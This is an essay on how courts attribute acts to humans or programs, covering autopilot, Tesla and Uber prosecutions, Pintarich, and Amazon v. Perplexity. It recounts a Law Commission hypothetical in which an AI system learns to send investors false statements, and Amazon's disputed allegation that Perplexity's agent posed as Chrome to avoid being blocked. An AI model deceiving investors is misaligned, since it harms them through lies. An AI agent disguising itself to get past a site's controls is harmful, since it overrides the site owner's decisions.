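# How courts decide whether a human or a program made a decision

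## What a court is asking when it asks who decided

When a dispute arises because a computer program steered a car, sold a share, refused an insurance claim or answered a customer, a court has to work out whose conduct it was. Lawyers call this attribution, which means treating an act, a statement or a state of mind as belonging to a particular person or company. Courts were attributing the actions of fairly simple machines long before AI agents existed, and their answers can look inconsistent.

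Courts have reached different results when people left part of a task to a machine. In *State v. Packin* (1969), the Superior Court of New Jersey upheld a speeding conviction against a motorist who said that he had set his cruise control to the limit and that the car then "took off". The court held that he was still driving. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia held by two judges to one that a tax office had not decided to waive a man's interest charges, although its letter to him naturally read as if it had. An official had generated the letter from a computer template without reading it.

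The courts reached different results because the legal rules differed, not because the machines did. One machine held a speed and the other filled in a form, and neither was AI in any modern sense. A speed limit protects other people on the road and a driver can break it without meaning to, so the New Jersey court only needed to find that someone was operating the car. The Australian statute gave officials a power to waive interest, and the majority held that using it required an official to reach a conclusion about the waiver, which no official had done. If New Jersey's offence had required an intention to speed, the motorist would have had a real defence.

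Courts therefore rarely ask "human or machine?" in the abstract. They ask whether somebody has met the requirement of a particular rule, and the requirements fall roughly under five questions:

1. Who did the act? Somebody drove, published, sold or gained access to a computer, and the rule applies to whoever that was. People can act through machines, as nobody doubts in the case of a typewriter.
2. Who was in control? This concerns power more than performance: who could have set the machine up differently, watched it or stopped it.
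3. On whose behalf did it happen? An employee's act or a representative's signature can count against someone who was not in the room.
4. Who knew or intended what? Perjury requires a witness who knew that a statement was false or did not believe it. Plenty of traffic offences require no state of mind at all.
5. Did a person exercise the judgement that the rule demands? Some rules reserve a decision for an official or a professional, and a plausible output does not satisfy them if nobody thought about the matter.

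Different questions about the same incident can have different answers, and sometimes one question has several. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, describes a healthcare provider that uses an AI system to help diagnose patients. The provider can stop using the system at any time but may have had little say in its design. The firm that prepared the training data never meets a patient but may have had considerable influence on how the system behaves. Both had some kind of control, which is a reason for caution about "meaningful human control", the demand that people keep enough understanding of an autonomous system, and enough power over it, to answer for what it does.

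### The legal vocabulary

In all five questions, the court is looking for a legal person, meaning a human being or an organisation that can hold rights, owe duties and appear in court in its own name. According to *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), most legal systems recognise natural persons, who are human beings, and juridical persons, such as companies. For an AI system, the candidates usually include the developer, who builds it, and the deployer, who puts it to use, though one company may be both.

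What a legal person stands to lose depends on the kind of case. In a civil case, one person sues another, usually for money, and must typically show that the claim is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and a conviction brings punishment. The Federal Court of Australia was hearing a third kind of case, a judicial review, in which a court checks whether a public authority has used its powers lawfully.

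Most crimes require both an act, or a failure to act, and an accompanying state of mind, called the mental element. Some civil claims have a mental element too. Intent means acting with the purpose of bringing about a result, and some rules also count near-certainty that the result will follow. Knowledge is easier for a prosecutor or claimant to prove, especially where the rule accepts constructive knowledge, which the law attributes to people because a reasonable person in their position would have known. Recklessness means being aware of a risk and unreasonably taking it.

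Software causes difficulty here because the court has to find the state of mind in a person. The Law Commission imagines a company that uses an AI system to handle all its correspondence with investors. The system learns that false statements bring in more money, and it sends them without any employee checking. Under English law, it is a crime to induce investments by knowingly or recklessly making false statements. Nobody at the company knew of any particular falsehood, so knowledge is hard to prove. Recklessness requires that the company was aware the system might send false statements and unreasonably took that risk. For either state of mind, the court will generally need a human being whose mind it can attribute to the company. The Commission thought that recklessness, too, might be difficult to establish. It may be easier than the Commission suggests, because the Commission also describes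 it as well known that AI systems make things up, and a company that let one write to investors unchecked would struggle to say that the possibility had never occurred to it.

To prove causation, a claimant normally has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct and was a reasonably foreseeable result of it. An unconnected event between the conduct and the harm can break the chain of causation. Negligence, the usual basis for civil claims about accidents, also requires that the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care.

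Harm can be foreseeable in law even if the risk was very small and nobody could have predicted exactly how the accident would happen. In another of the Law Commission's examples, a household robot that has passed rigorous testing injures an infant while cleaning, for reasons nobody can discover. It is foreseeable that a machine moving around the same rooms as a baby might hurt the baby somehow. The maker would therefore do better to argue that it took every reasonable precaution than that the injury was unforeseeable. If it did take those precautions, it breached no duty, and the family's negligence claim fails even though the harm was foreseeable.

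Strict liability removes that argument because it does not depend on fault or state of mind. Legislatures have used it widely for defective products. Vicarious liability does not require the defendant to be at fault either, but it does require that somebody committed a wrong. For example, a delivery firm pays for damage its driver carelessly causes on his round, even if it chose and trained him well.

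The law of agency covers people who act for others. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) takes its definition of agency from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential American summary of the case law. Under that definition, two persons agree that one of them, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. The agent can then change the principal's legal position, for example by making a contract that binds the principal. Agents who exceed their authority are themselves responsible for doing so. In one of the paper's examples, the principal allows $100 for sending a document overnight and the agent spends $150, so the agent may have to pay the extra $50.

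Software does not enter into agreements or face penalties, so calling it an "AI agent" does not make it an agent in law. Riedl and Desai nevertheless think agency law offers good guidance on how such software should behave. They argue that it should be loyal to its user rather than to the platform that supplies it. That is a sensible design goal, but meeting it would not make the software a legal party.

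### Why nobody can sue the program

The Law Commission notes that a program is not a legal person, so nobody can sue or prosecute one. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, took the same view in its statement on AI harms, completed in July 2026. *AI and liability* (2026), a summary of that statement by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that an AI cannot be liable for the harm its use causes because it has no legal personhood. The statement does not bind any court, although Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* reports that courts have widely cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. Other countries seem to take the same position. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that no AI system has yet received legal personhood. Saudi Arabia announced "citizenship"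 for a robot named Sophia in 2017, but some commentators put this down to publicity.

This result is not logically necessary. Legal systems have granted personhood to companies, temples in India and a river in New Zealand, and maritime law can treat a ship as a defendant. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes that the law could do the same for some AI agents. Its most persuasive example is a system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and is still running years after its owner has died. A court trying to trace that system's conduct to a living person might find no one.

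Most systems have an owner, though, and the objections are strong for those systems. An injured person could win against a program that owns nothing, while the people who profited from it escape liability. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) raises this problem and acknowledges that compulsory insurance or human oversight might deal with it, but only with substantial changes to existing law. *Operational Agency* (2026) instead proposes a structured way of using evidence to trace the system's behaviour to the persons whose choices it carries out. *Law at the Speed of AI* attributes a halfway arrangement to the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, who suggests that existing company statutes may already allow a program to direct a limited liability company. The defendant would still be the company rather than the program.

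Most legislators who have acted on the question have wanted to settle it. Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 enacted laws denying AI legal personhood, and The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists bills pending in several more American states. The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill said it would stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". California addressed the same worry with a 2025 law that, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still dispute causation and foreseeability.

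In a case about a program, a court must therefore hold a human being, an organisation or nobody liable. Lawyers call the last outcome a liability gap. Such a gap is not always a defect in the law, since much of the harm people do to one another without software also leaves no one liable.

### What the programmer foresaw

How hard it is to trace a decision from a program back to a person depends on the kind of program. A deterministic program follows rules that its programmer wrote and always gives the same output for the same input. A tax office's letter template is close to the simplest case. When such a program goes wrong, an expert can read the rules, find the faulty one and ask the programmer what it was for.

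A learned model has no such rule to find. The developer writes a training procedure, which adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model performs well on example data. Large language models are made this way. The important difference is that nobody wrote the rule behind a given output, and usually nobody can state it afterwards. Repeatability doesn't distinguish the two kinds of program, because an engineer can often make a learned model repeat itself exactly. According to the law firm CMS's summary, the Taskforce's draft statement defines AI by this missing rule, as technology whose outputs nobody determined or programmed in advance. It describes the link between input and output as unpredictable, the reasoning as opaque, and the user's control over the output as limited.

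An AI agent is software built on such a model that plans and carries out steps towards a goal. Someone who asks an AI agent to arrange a holiday may let it choose the destination, compare hotels, buy the flights and perhaps negotiate the room rate with the hotel's own AI agent. Baker McKenzie describes the legal effect as a move from content into conduct. Disputes about chatbots have mostly concerned what went into them and what came out. An AI agent can also log in to a system, spend money or commit its user to a deal. The user chose the goal but not the steps, and the developer of the underlying model may not know who the user is.

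All this matters most when a legal rule depends on what a programmer foresaw or meant. Suppose a shop's program sells goods at an absurd price. If the program is deterministic, the programmer can say when she expected it to sell and at what prices. If a learned model set the price, she probably had no specific expectation about that sale. If an AI agent made the sale, it is unclear whom to ask, because the model's developer, the firm that turned the model into a product and the shopkeeper who typed the instructions each contributed to it.

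The court could find that nobody had the relevant state of mind, but that rewards people for knowing little about their own systems. Or it could ask more generally whether someone should have expected this broad kind of trouble. If everyone knows the software is unpredictable, the answer will nearly always be yes. The Law Commission raised this problem when discussing its household robot. It remarked that with AI "unexpected outcomes are expected", but did not settle whether every harm from such a system is foreseeable for that reason alone.

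## When the program is a tool and the act is its user's

A court can sometimes avoid asking what a programmer foresaw by treating the program as a tool, no different from a typewriter. The argument runs as follows:

1. The rule applies to persons. It forbids a person to publish a lie, for example, or to enter a computer.
2. A program is not a person.
3. So the act belongs to a person who used the program.

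The first two steps are usually safe, but the third does not follow from them, because it is possible that nobody did the act. To reach the third step, a court has to find that somebody was using the program to do this particular thing. Some statutes settle that question, as American statutes on "electronic agents" do for contracts, but many leave it to the court.

Even then, the argument only attributes the act to "a person", and several people may be using the same AI agent. A shopper who asks an agent to buy detergent is using it, and so, arguably, is the company whose servers tell it where to click. Judge Milan Smith (2026) had to choose between the two in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.*, the first federal appeals court opinion on AI agents and American anti-hacking law.

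### Shopping on Amazon with another company's AI

The AI company Perplexity released a web browser called Comet in 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, like Google Chrome, and has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. The opinion and a commentary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini describe what happens when a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon:

1. Comet requests a page from Amazon's server and displays it on the user's screen.
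2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, along with the user's instructions.
3. Perplexity's servers work out the next step and send it back to the Assistant.
4. The Assistant carries out that step in the browser, and the browser sends any new request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers therefore direct the shopping without ever connecting to Amazon's. Only the user's browser does that.

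Amazon objected both before and after Comet came out. It also tried to block the Assistant, but this was difficult because of Comet's user-agent string, the short label a browser normally sends each website to name the software. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's allegation that Comet sent the same label as Google Chrome, so the Assistant looked like a human customer. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the label after Amazon had once blocked the Assistant.

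In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. The CFAA makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. It also lets victims sue if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. Amazon asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops the defendant's conduct until the trial. Courts generally grant one only if the claimant shows that it is likely to win.

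Judge Maxine Chesney granted the injunction on 9 March 2026, though she had indicated it was a close call. She found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, explains that the customers' permission was not enough. The order never took effect, because the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, suspended it during the appeal. On 4 August the appeals court set it aside.

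### Why the court chose the user

Judge Chesney had focused on authorisation. Smith and his two colleagues started with whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all, and concluded that it probably had not. In their view, the user accessed them with help from the Assistant.

The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation. Smith took this to mean a person and held that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". But the statutory definition he quoted includes corporations and companies, so the person who accessed the computer could equally be Perplexity or the shopper.

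Smith decided between them based on the route the data took. The Supreme Court had said in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that access means entering a computer system or some part of it. Perplexity's servers received pictures from the user's computer and sent instructions back to it. Smith held that this alone did not amount to entering Amazon's servers.

Perplexity had compared Comet with Safari, Apple's browser. Nobody thinks that Apple enters Amazon's computers when a Safari user shops there, even if Safari fills in the address and card number. Amazon replied that Safari only displays pages, whereas the Assistant acts autonomously and, in Perplexity's words, "behaves like an efficient human shopper". The comparison does seem to fail at the third step above, because Apple's servers do not look at the page and decide where to click. But this difference matters only if access means deciding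 what to do on a website. If access means connecting to the website, Comet and Safari are alike, and the court's reasoning was closer to this second view. Smith did not adopt the comparison outright. He accepted that the Assistant appeared to do more than the browser extension in *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), which passively collected data that Facebook had already sent to its users, and he thought that no earlier case was a perfect match.

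The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve a genuine ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Amazon's case was civil, but the same words define the crime, so they have to mean the same thing in civil and criminal cases. Smith worried that if Perplexity was an intruder, ordinary shoppers might be guilty of conspiring with or helping it. This is a good reason for caution with the CFAA, but also a reason not to expect the same result under, say, negligence law, where a court has no duty to read doubtful words in the defendant's favour.

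The opinion is least convincing on the California statute, which also covers a person who *causes* someone else's computer "to be accessed". Perplexity's instructions cause the Assistant to click, and the click causes the browser to contact Amazon. Smith acknowledged that California's definition of access might be broader, but he held that the two claims had to succeed or fail together because the focus was still on the person who accessed the computer or caused the access. That is true, but it does not explain why Perplexity was not causing the access.

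The court left a good deal undecided:

- whether Perplexity might, on different evidence, control the Assistant in such a way that Perplexity itself enters Amazon's servers;
- the rest of the CFAA claim, including whether the access was authorised and which losses count;
- whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions under other rules, such as the law of tort, which covers civil wrongs like negligence and trespass;
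- how the law should treat AI agents in general, since Smith confined the ruling to the technology that the parties had described.

The appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, so the court predicted that Amazon would fail to prove access but did not finally decide the claim.

On 18 August, Amazon asked for a rehearing before a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges, arguing that the panel had reviewed Judge Chesney's decision by the wrong standard (Mealey's, *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review*, 2026). The court rejected Amazon's latest bid on 10 September and left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The dispute returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes the complaint as relying on contract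 law rather than hacking law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers do. The ruling depended heavily on what those servers do, so it may help Perplexity much less if Amazon can prove that Perplexity misdescribed the data's route.

### Who presses the button?

Judge Chesney's injunction had support in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), where the Ninth Circuit held a company liable under the CFAA for what it did with its users' consent. Power Ventures ran a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. It rewarded users for inviting others, and the promotion caused messages to go to users' friends inside Facebook. Power Ventures carried on after Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the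 case allows a platform to shut out a third party even where users have willingly shared their passwords with that party. Amazon had similarly told Perplexity to stop.

Smith distinguished the case because the earlier judges had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and had focused on authorisation. A court may treat an assumption as less than a ruling, but that does not explain why Power's conduct should count as access and Perplexity's should not. A better explanation, though Smith did not put it this way, may be that the promotion was Power's idea and served Power's interests, while the Assistant carries out tasks that the user thought of.

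Courts have had the same difficulty in copyright law. In 2008 a federal appeals court had to decide whether the cable company Cablevision or its customers made the copies when customers remotely recorded television programmes on the company's equipment instead of a box at home. The court held that the customers made them, because they pressed the button. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, discusses the case in comments attached to McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*.

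Courts held that Cablevision's customers and Comet's users had acted for themselves, but for different reasons. Cablevision was not the copier even though its own machines did all the copying. If what counts is who pressed the button, the location of the machines should matter little, and the Ninth Circuit did not need to pay so much attention to the route the data took. The statutes differ, so both decisions can be right, but they support different defences for a provider who relies on both.

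Pressing "record" is also a much more complete instruction than most people give an AI agent. The customer picks the programme and the machine copies it, whereas Comet's user may give one instruction and Perplexity's servers then determine the next ten clicks.

### Changing the facts

Suppose that Perplexity moved the browser to its own servers and let users watch the shopping on their phones. The shopper would give the same instruction and receive the same detergent, but Perplexity's computers would now connect to Amazon's. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that a design in which the agent contacts the website directly may lead to a different result, and Wilson Sonsini advises providers to avoid such connections. They are probably right, though it is odd that the answer depends on something the shopper would never notice. The distinction is easiest to defend as specific to the CFAA, which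 is about entering computers, much as trespass is about entering land, so it matters whose computer made the connection. The same reasoning would not justify the distinction in a rule about who bought the detergent.

Suppose the browser is on the user's computer again, but her instruction is vague. She tells the Assistant to keep the house supplied for under $200 a week, leaves the computer running and goes to bed. At three in the morning, the Assistant logs in to an online shop that has forbidden AI agents. The data take the same route as before, so on the Ninth Circuit's reasoning the user is still the person whose browser accessed the site. But the CFAA requires *intentional* access, and she was asleep and may have forgotten that she had an account there.

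Perplexity argued in the Amazon case that the Assistant has no intent apart from what its user directs it to do. That argument is persuasive when the user has named both the shop and the product, but much less so here. A court could say that she intended whatever visits the task required, as a passenger who asks for the quickest route accepts the streets the driver picks. It could also say that Perplexity had the kind of control that Smith left open, because its servers chose the shop. Or it could find that nobody intentionally accessed anything and so nobody broke this law, though the shop might still have a claim in contract or tort.

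In a third version, the user's instruction is still precise, but Perplexity adds a purpose of its own. While fetching the detergent, the Assistant also visits several hundred other product pages and saves the prices for a database that Perplexity sells. Every request still comes from the user's browser, but it would be strange to hold that the user accessed those pages and Perplexity merely received screenshots. This version is closer to *Power Ventures*. It suggests that, even under the CFAA, a court would want to consider whose purpose the visits served as well as the route the data took.

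### When nobody has made a statement

American courts generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. If a bystander told a friend that the traffic light was red, the friend usually cannot repeat this at trial, because the other side has no chance to question the bystander. The Federal Rules of Evidence define a statement as a person's assertion, so a party can sometimes overcome a hearsay objection by arguing that a machine, not a person, produced the evidence.

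The Ninth Circuit applied that definition to a marker on a digital map in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015). Software had placed the marker, so no person had asserted anything and the hearsay rule did not exclude it. If someone had placed the marker by hand, it would have been that person's assertion about a location, and the rule would have applied.

Here the court took only the first two steps of the tool argument. The rule applies to persons and the software is not one, but the court did not go on to treat the marker as the user's statement. Someone must have asked for the map, just as someone asks the Assistant for detergent, but that person was not vouching for where the marker would land.

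The different treatment makes sense because the rules have different purposes. Cross-examination tests a witness's honesty, memory and eyesight, which a map doesn't have. Software can still be wrong, so the party relying on it has to show that it works properly. This may be harder for generative AI than for a map. Suppose an AI agent infers from an email that a delivery arrived at noon and records this in its own log. No person asserted it, so the hearsay rule might not exclude the entry, even though it could be as unreliable as gossip. If the agent had only tidied up a note that an employee dictated, the statement would be the employee's.

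### Objections to the tool view

At the hearing in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Judge Eric Tung said that much of the case depended on the proper analogy for an AI agent, according to a news report carried by Stockopedia. He suggested that one could see the user as "giving the key to Perplexity", which then goes in. Amazon compares the agent to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Perplexity called its Assistant "mere computer software" in court, but in public it accused Amazon of not believing in people's right "to hire labor, to have an assistant or an employee", as Customer Experience Dive reports. The public comparison is legally worse for Perplexity, because an employee is a person, and a shop can usually turn away a customer's personal shopper, whatever the customer wants.

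Amazon argued more broadly in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" for powerful AI agents (quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, 2026). The court answered that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon has since done so with Muse, an AI agent from Meta. Constantin reports that people who sent Muse to Amazon in September 2026 saw a notice that its continued access violated Amazon's Conditions of Use.

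That answer is only partly satisfactory. A website cannot easily block an agent it cannot recognise, and Amazon says that Muse, too, does not identify itself while browsing. The conditions are also a contract with Amazon's customers, and a shop is presumably very reluctant to sue its customers.

Users may also be at risk. Goldman asks what happens to them if Perplexity isn't liable, since Amazon might bring CFAA or other claims against them instead. The court wanted to protect shoppers from criminal liability as Perplexity's helpers, but under its reasoning they are the ones who accessed Amazon's computers. A shopper who logs in to her own account and looks at her own orders should have a good defence under the CFAA. After *Van Buren*, someone who is allowed to use a computer breaks that law by entering parts of it that are off limits to them, not merely by having an improper purpose. Her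 defence would be weaker if Amazon had closed her account and the Assistant had found a way back in.

Supporters of the ruling think it simply describes what happens. EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, holds that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. McCarthy, who had called Judge Chesney's decision "shockingly poor", considers the new precedent better than the old one, though he thinks Perplexity may not be safe yet. Goldman is more doubtful. He expects courts to examine what each provider does to help its users, and to treat the provider as the actor once it crosses "some undefined and currently invisible line". He thinks this would produce inconsistent judgments and expensive lawsuits.

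Goldman's example is *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, a 2007 case about software for buying up scarce concert tickets. He calls the facts murky, but as he understands them, ticket brokers ran the software themselves, and RMG kept helping by routing their requests through a range of internet addresses, which made the requests harder to block. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories.

A rule that always held the provider responsible would be wrong in easy cases, though it would be clearer. If a man tells a general-purpose AI agent to break into his neighbour's email account and it succeeds, he has broken in, even though the provider's servers generated the steps. The provider may be responsible too. The tool argument allows an act to belong to more than one person, and criminal law has long punished people who help with a crime alongside those who commit it. The Ninth Circuit treated the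 act as either the user's or Perplexity's, which may have been right for a statute about entering computers, but courts need not do the same under every other rule.

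## Who is driving when the vehicle steers itself

The Ninth Circuit left open the possibility that Perplexity controls its Assistant closely enough to be the one entering Amazon's servers, but did not have to define control. Judges in road and air accident cases have had more practice applying the concept, because vehicles could hold a speed or a course on their own long before anyone used AI to drive them.

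These judges use "control" to mean the power to intervene combined with a duty to keep watch. A hand on the wheel is good evidence of both, but a driver who takes her hands off still has the power and the duty. Someone who lacks either is usually not in control. In *State v. Baker* (1977), the Court of Appeals of Kansas discussed an example of each. A New York court had refused to convict a man of entering private property when he was only a passenger in the car that entered it, with no duty to steer. Minnesota's Supreme Court had cleared a driver whose brakes failed without warning, leaving him unable to stop at a flashing red light.

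### Cruise control and a wartime fighter

Milton Packin's speeding case in New Jersey was easy to decide under this test. Radar recorded him at 69 miles per hour in a 50 zone. A mechanic had repaired his cruise control early that morning, and Packin said he did not look at the speedometer after setting it. The Superior Court of New Jersey pointed out that he only had to touch the brake to disengage the device. He could have slowed down but did not do so in time because he was not watching his speed. Arguably, he should have watched it more closely than usual because the device had just been repaired.

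Kansas prosecuted Keith Baker for driving at 77 mph in a 55 mph zone. He offered evidence that his cruise control had stuck in the "accelerate" position, and that hitting the off button, hitting the coast button and tapping the brakes had not worked immediately. The trial judge refused to hear the evidence and fined him $10. On appeal, Baker conceded that speeding required no intent in Kansas, but argued that it still required a voluntary act and that a car accelerating against his wishes was not one.

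The appeal court accepted that a driver would have a defence if the speeding resulted from something unforeseen that he did not cause and could not prevent. But it distinguished a stuck cruise control from failed brakes or a failed throttle, which are essential to operating a car. Baker had voluntarily delegated part of his control to a device he could have done without, so the speeding was his act. The court also noted that he had evidently managed to stop when the police told him to.

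*Baker* is harsher than *Packin*. Packin could have avoided the offence by paying attention, whereas Baker said he was paying attention but briefly could not control the device. The court in effect held that by switching it on, he took the risk that it would stick. That is tolerable when the penalty is $10 but would be much harder to defend for an offence that carries a prison sentence. Courts disagreed even about whether to excuse drivers when an essential part failed. A Connecticut court excused a speeding driver whose throttle spring had broken, while Ohio's Supreme Court reinstated the conviction of a bus driver whose brakes had failed, although maintaining them was not his job.

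*Brouse v. United States* (1949) concerned a collision between an army "Black Widow" fighter and a light aircraft over Wauseon, Ohio, in July 1947. The fighter was flying at 220 miles per hour under what the federal district court called "robot control", and the collision killed the two people on board the light aircraft. The army pilot testified that he had looked in every direction at 15-second intervals. He never saw the other plane, and did not know he had hit one until he returned to base.

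Judge Freed held that those in charge of a plane under robot control must still keep "a proper and constant lookout", particularly on an established airway. At 220 miles per hour, a plane covers nearly a mile in 15 seconds, so the pilot's own account did not describe a constant lookout. The government had to compensate the families. Nobody seems to have argued that the autopilot was flying the plane and the pilot was therefore blameless. It is hard to see how that argument could have helped, since the autopilot held a course but could not see other aircraft, and the pilot still had to look out for them.

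### The same reasoning applied to Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead, but Tesla tells drivers to watch the road and be ready to take over. Engineers class such systems as Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions and alerts a human to take over when necessary. A Level 4 car drives without human help in the area and conditions it was built for.

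Electrek's *Tesla driver unsuccessfully tries to get out of tickets using Autopilot defense* describes a Dutch motorist who was fined twice for holding a phone at the wheel. He told the first court that he had not been driving because Autopilot was on. On 31 July 2019 the Court of Appeal of Arnhem-Leeuwarden ruled on both fines. In one case it held that he was still the driver while Autopilot was on, and so was not allowed to hold the phone. In the other it could not establish whether Autopilot had been on, which is a practical problem for any driver who uses this defence.

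A Swiss court gave fuller reasons. On 17 March 2016 a man's Tesla, running on Autopilot, hit a trailer marking roadworks on the motorway towards Bern at about 100 kilometres per hour. The day was clear, and signs 500 and 300 metres earlier had announced the roadworks. Nobody was hurt, but the damage was about 200,000 francs. The car had recorded no steering or braking by the driver in the two minutes before the crash.

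The police and prosecutors blamed his phone, because he had sent a WhatsApp message shortly before the crash. The judge was not satisfied with this explanation, according to the English version of the judgment, the Regional Court Emmental-Oberaargau's *Case Translation* (2020). The man sent the message 117 seconds before the collision and would have reached the first sign about 99 seconds after sending it. Nobody could prove that the phone was still distracting him. The court convicted him of a gross traffic violation anyway, because someone who hits a large obstacle on a clear day without braking cannot have been watching the road, whatever he was doing instead. The court announced the verdict on 30 November 2017, and the translation dates the decision 30 May 2018.

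The court then had to explain why he was the "driver", a word that Swiss law did not define. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty, required every moving vehicle to have a driver, and Switzerland had licensed the Tesla on that basis. The court concluded that the man behind the wheel was the driver because, if he was not, no human was. It based his duties on an old decision of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, under which a driver must remain "the master of the machine" and be able to act on it at any time.

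The elimination argument depends on the premise that there must be a driver. Vellinga (2019), in *Automated driving and its challenges to international traffic law*, describes the driver as a central concept in the traffic treaties, and one that automated vehicles challenge. The premise was still fair to this defendant, because Tesla had instructed him to keep his eyes on the road at all times and warned that the system might not brake for stationary vehicles. The court suspected that he had trusted Autopilot too much. It held that this could not excuse him, but that it would take his misplaced trust into account in sentencing.

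The court was also wary of Tesla's evidence. According to the company's undated, unsigned report on the car's data, a vehicle ahead had moved out of the way one or two seconds before the crash. The driver of that vehicle testified that he had changed lanes well before then, and the court believed him, remarking that Tesla was "not necessarily neutral in this case". This problem is likely to recur, because the best record of whether a person or a program was steering often belongs to the company that made the program.

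In March 2020, a Japanese court also held that the man behind the wheel of a Tesla, not Autopilot, was the driver. He had dozed off and killed a man standing on a motorway, and the court sentenced him to three years in prison.

On 13 February 2026, China's Supreme People's Court went further by publishing a guiding case, which lower courts are meant to consult when they decide similar ones. According to China Daily's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026), a man named Wang had been drinking before he switched on his car's assisted driving. He used an illegal device to defeat the system's monitoring, moved to the passenger seat and fell asleep. The device imitated a hand gripping the wheel, according to The Star's *Drivers responsible despite autonomous technology*. The car stopped near his destination and blocked the road, and passers-by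 called the police. The trial court sentenced Wang to a month and 15 days in detention and fined him 4,000 yuan, about $580.

The Supreme People's Court held that the driver "is still the one who actually performs the driving tasks". This makes more sense as a statement about duty than as a literal description, since Wang was asleep in the passenger seat. Wei Zhezhe's *辅助驾驶,车主不能免责!最高法首发指导性案例* (2026), the People's Daily account of the ruling, states the rule more precisely. People who activate assisted driving and use a device they have fitted to evade its monitoring are responsible as drivers, even if they are not in the driver's seat. Wang had deliberately given up his power to intervene. If that had ended his duty, a drunk driver could strengthen his defence by leaving the driver's seat. Caixin's *China's Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026) adds an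 important limit, that the rule holds only until cars achieve full autonomy.

### Two American prosecutions

Rafaela Vasquez and Kevin Aziz Riad faced criminal charges in the United States after cars that were partly or wholly driving themselves killed people. Neither case went to trial, so neither produced a ruling on who was in control of the car.

Vasquez was the backup driver in a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the road. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to identify what she was or detect that she was moving into the car's path. Uber had deactivated the automatic emergency braking and relied on Vasquez to step in. The authorities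 said Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she was looking at a messaging program that Uber employees used for work.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. "The defendant had one job and one job only," the prosecutor told the judge. That is a strong point under the supervision test, since Vasquez could brake and Uber was paying her to watch. But Uber also had a good deal of power, since it could have left the emergency braking on or put a second employee in the car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, called her failure to monitor the road the main cause, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures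 and ineffective oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors. Prosecutors had already declined to charge the company.

Aziz Riad was driving his Tesla in Gardena, California, in December 2019 when it ran a red light at 74 miles per hour, apparently on Autopilot, and killed two people in a Honda Civic. His case is thought to be the first American felony prosecution of someone using such a system, according to Autobody News' *Tesla Driver in Fatal Model S Crash in CA Gets Probation*. He pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence, which means he accepted conviction without admitting guilt. He could have gone to prison for more than seven years, but the judge gave him two years' probation in June 2023, and he later had to pay $23,000 in restitution.

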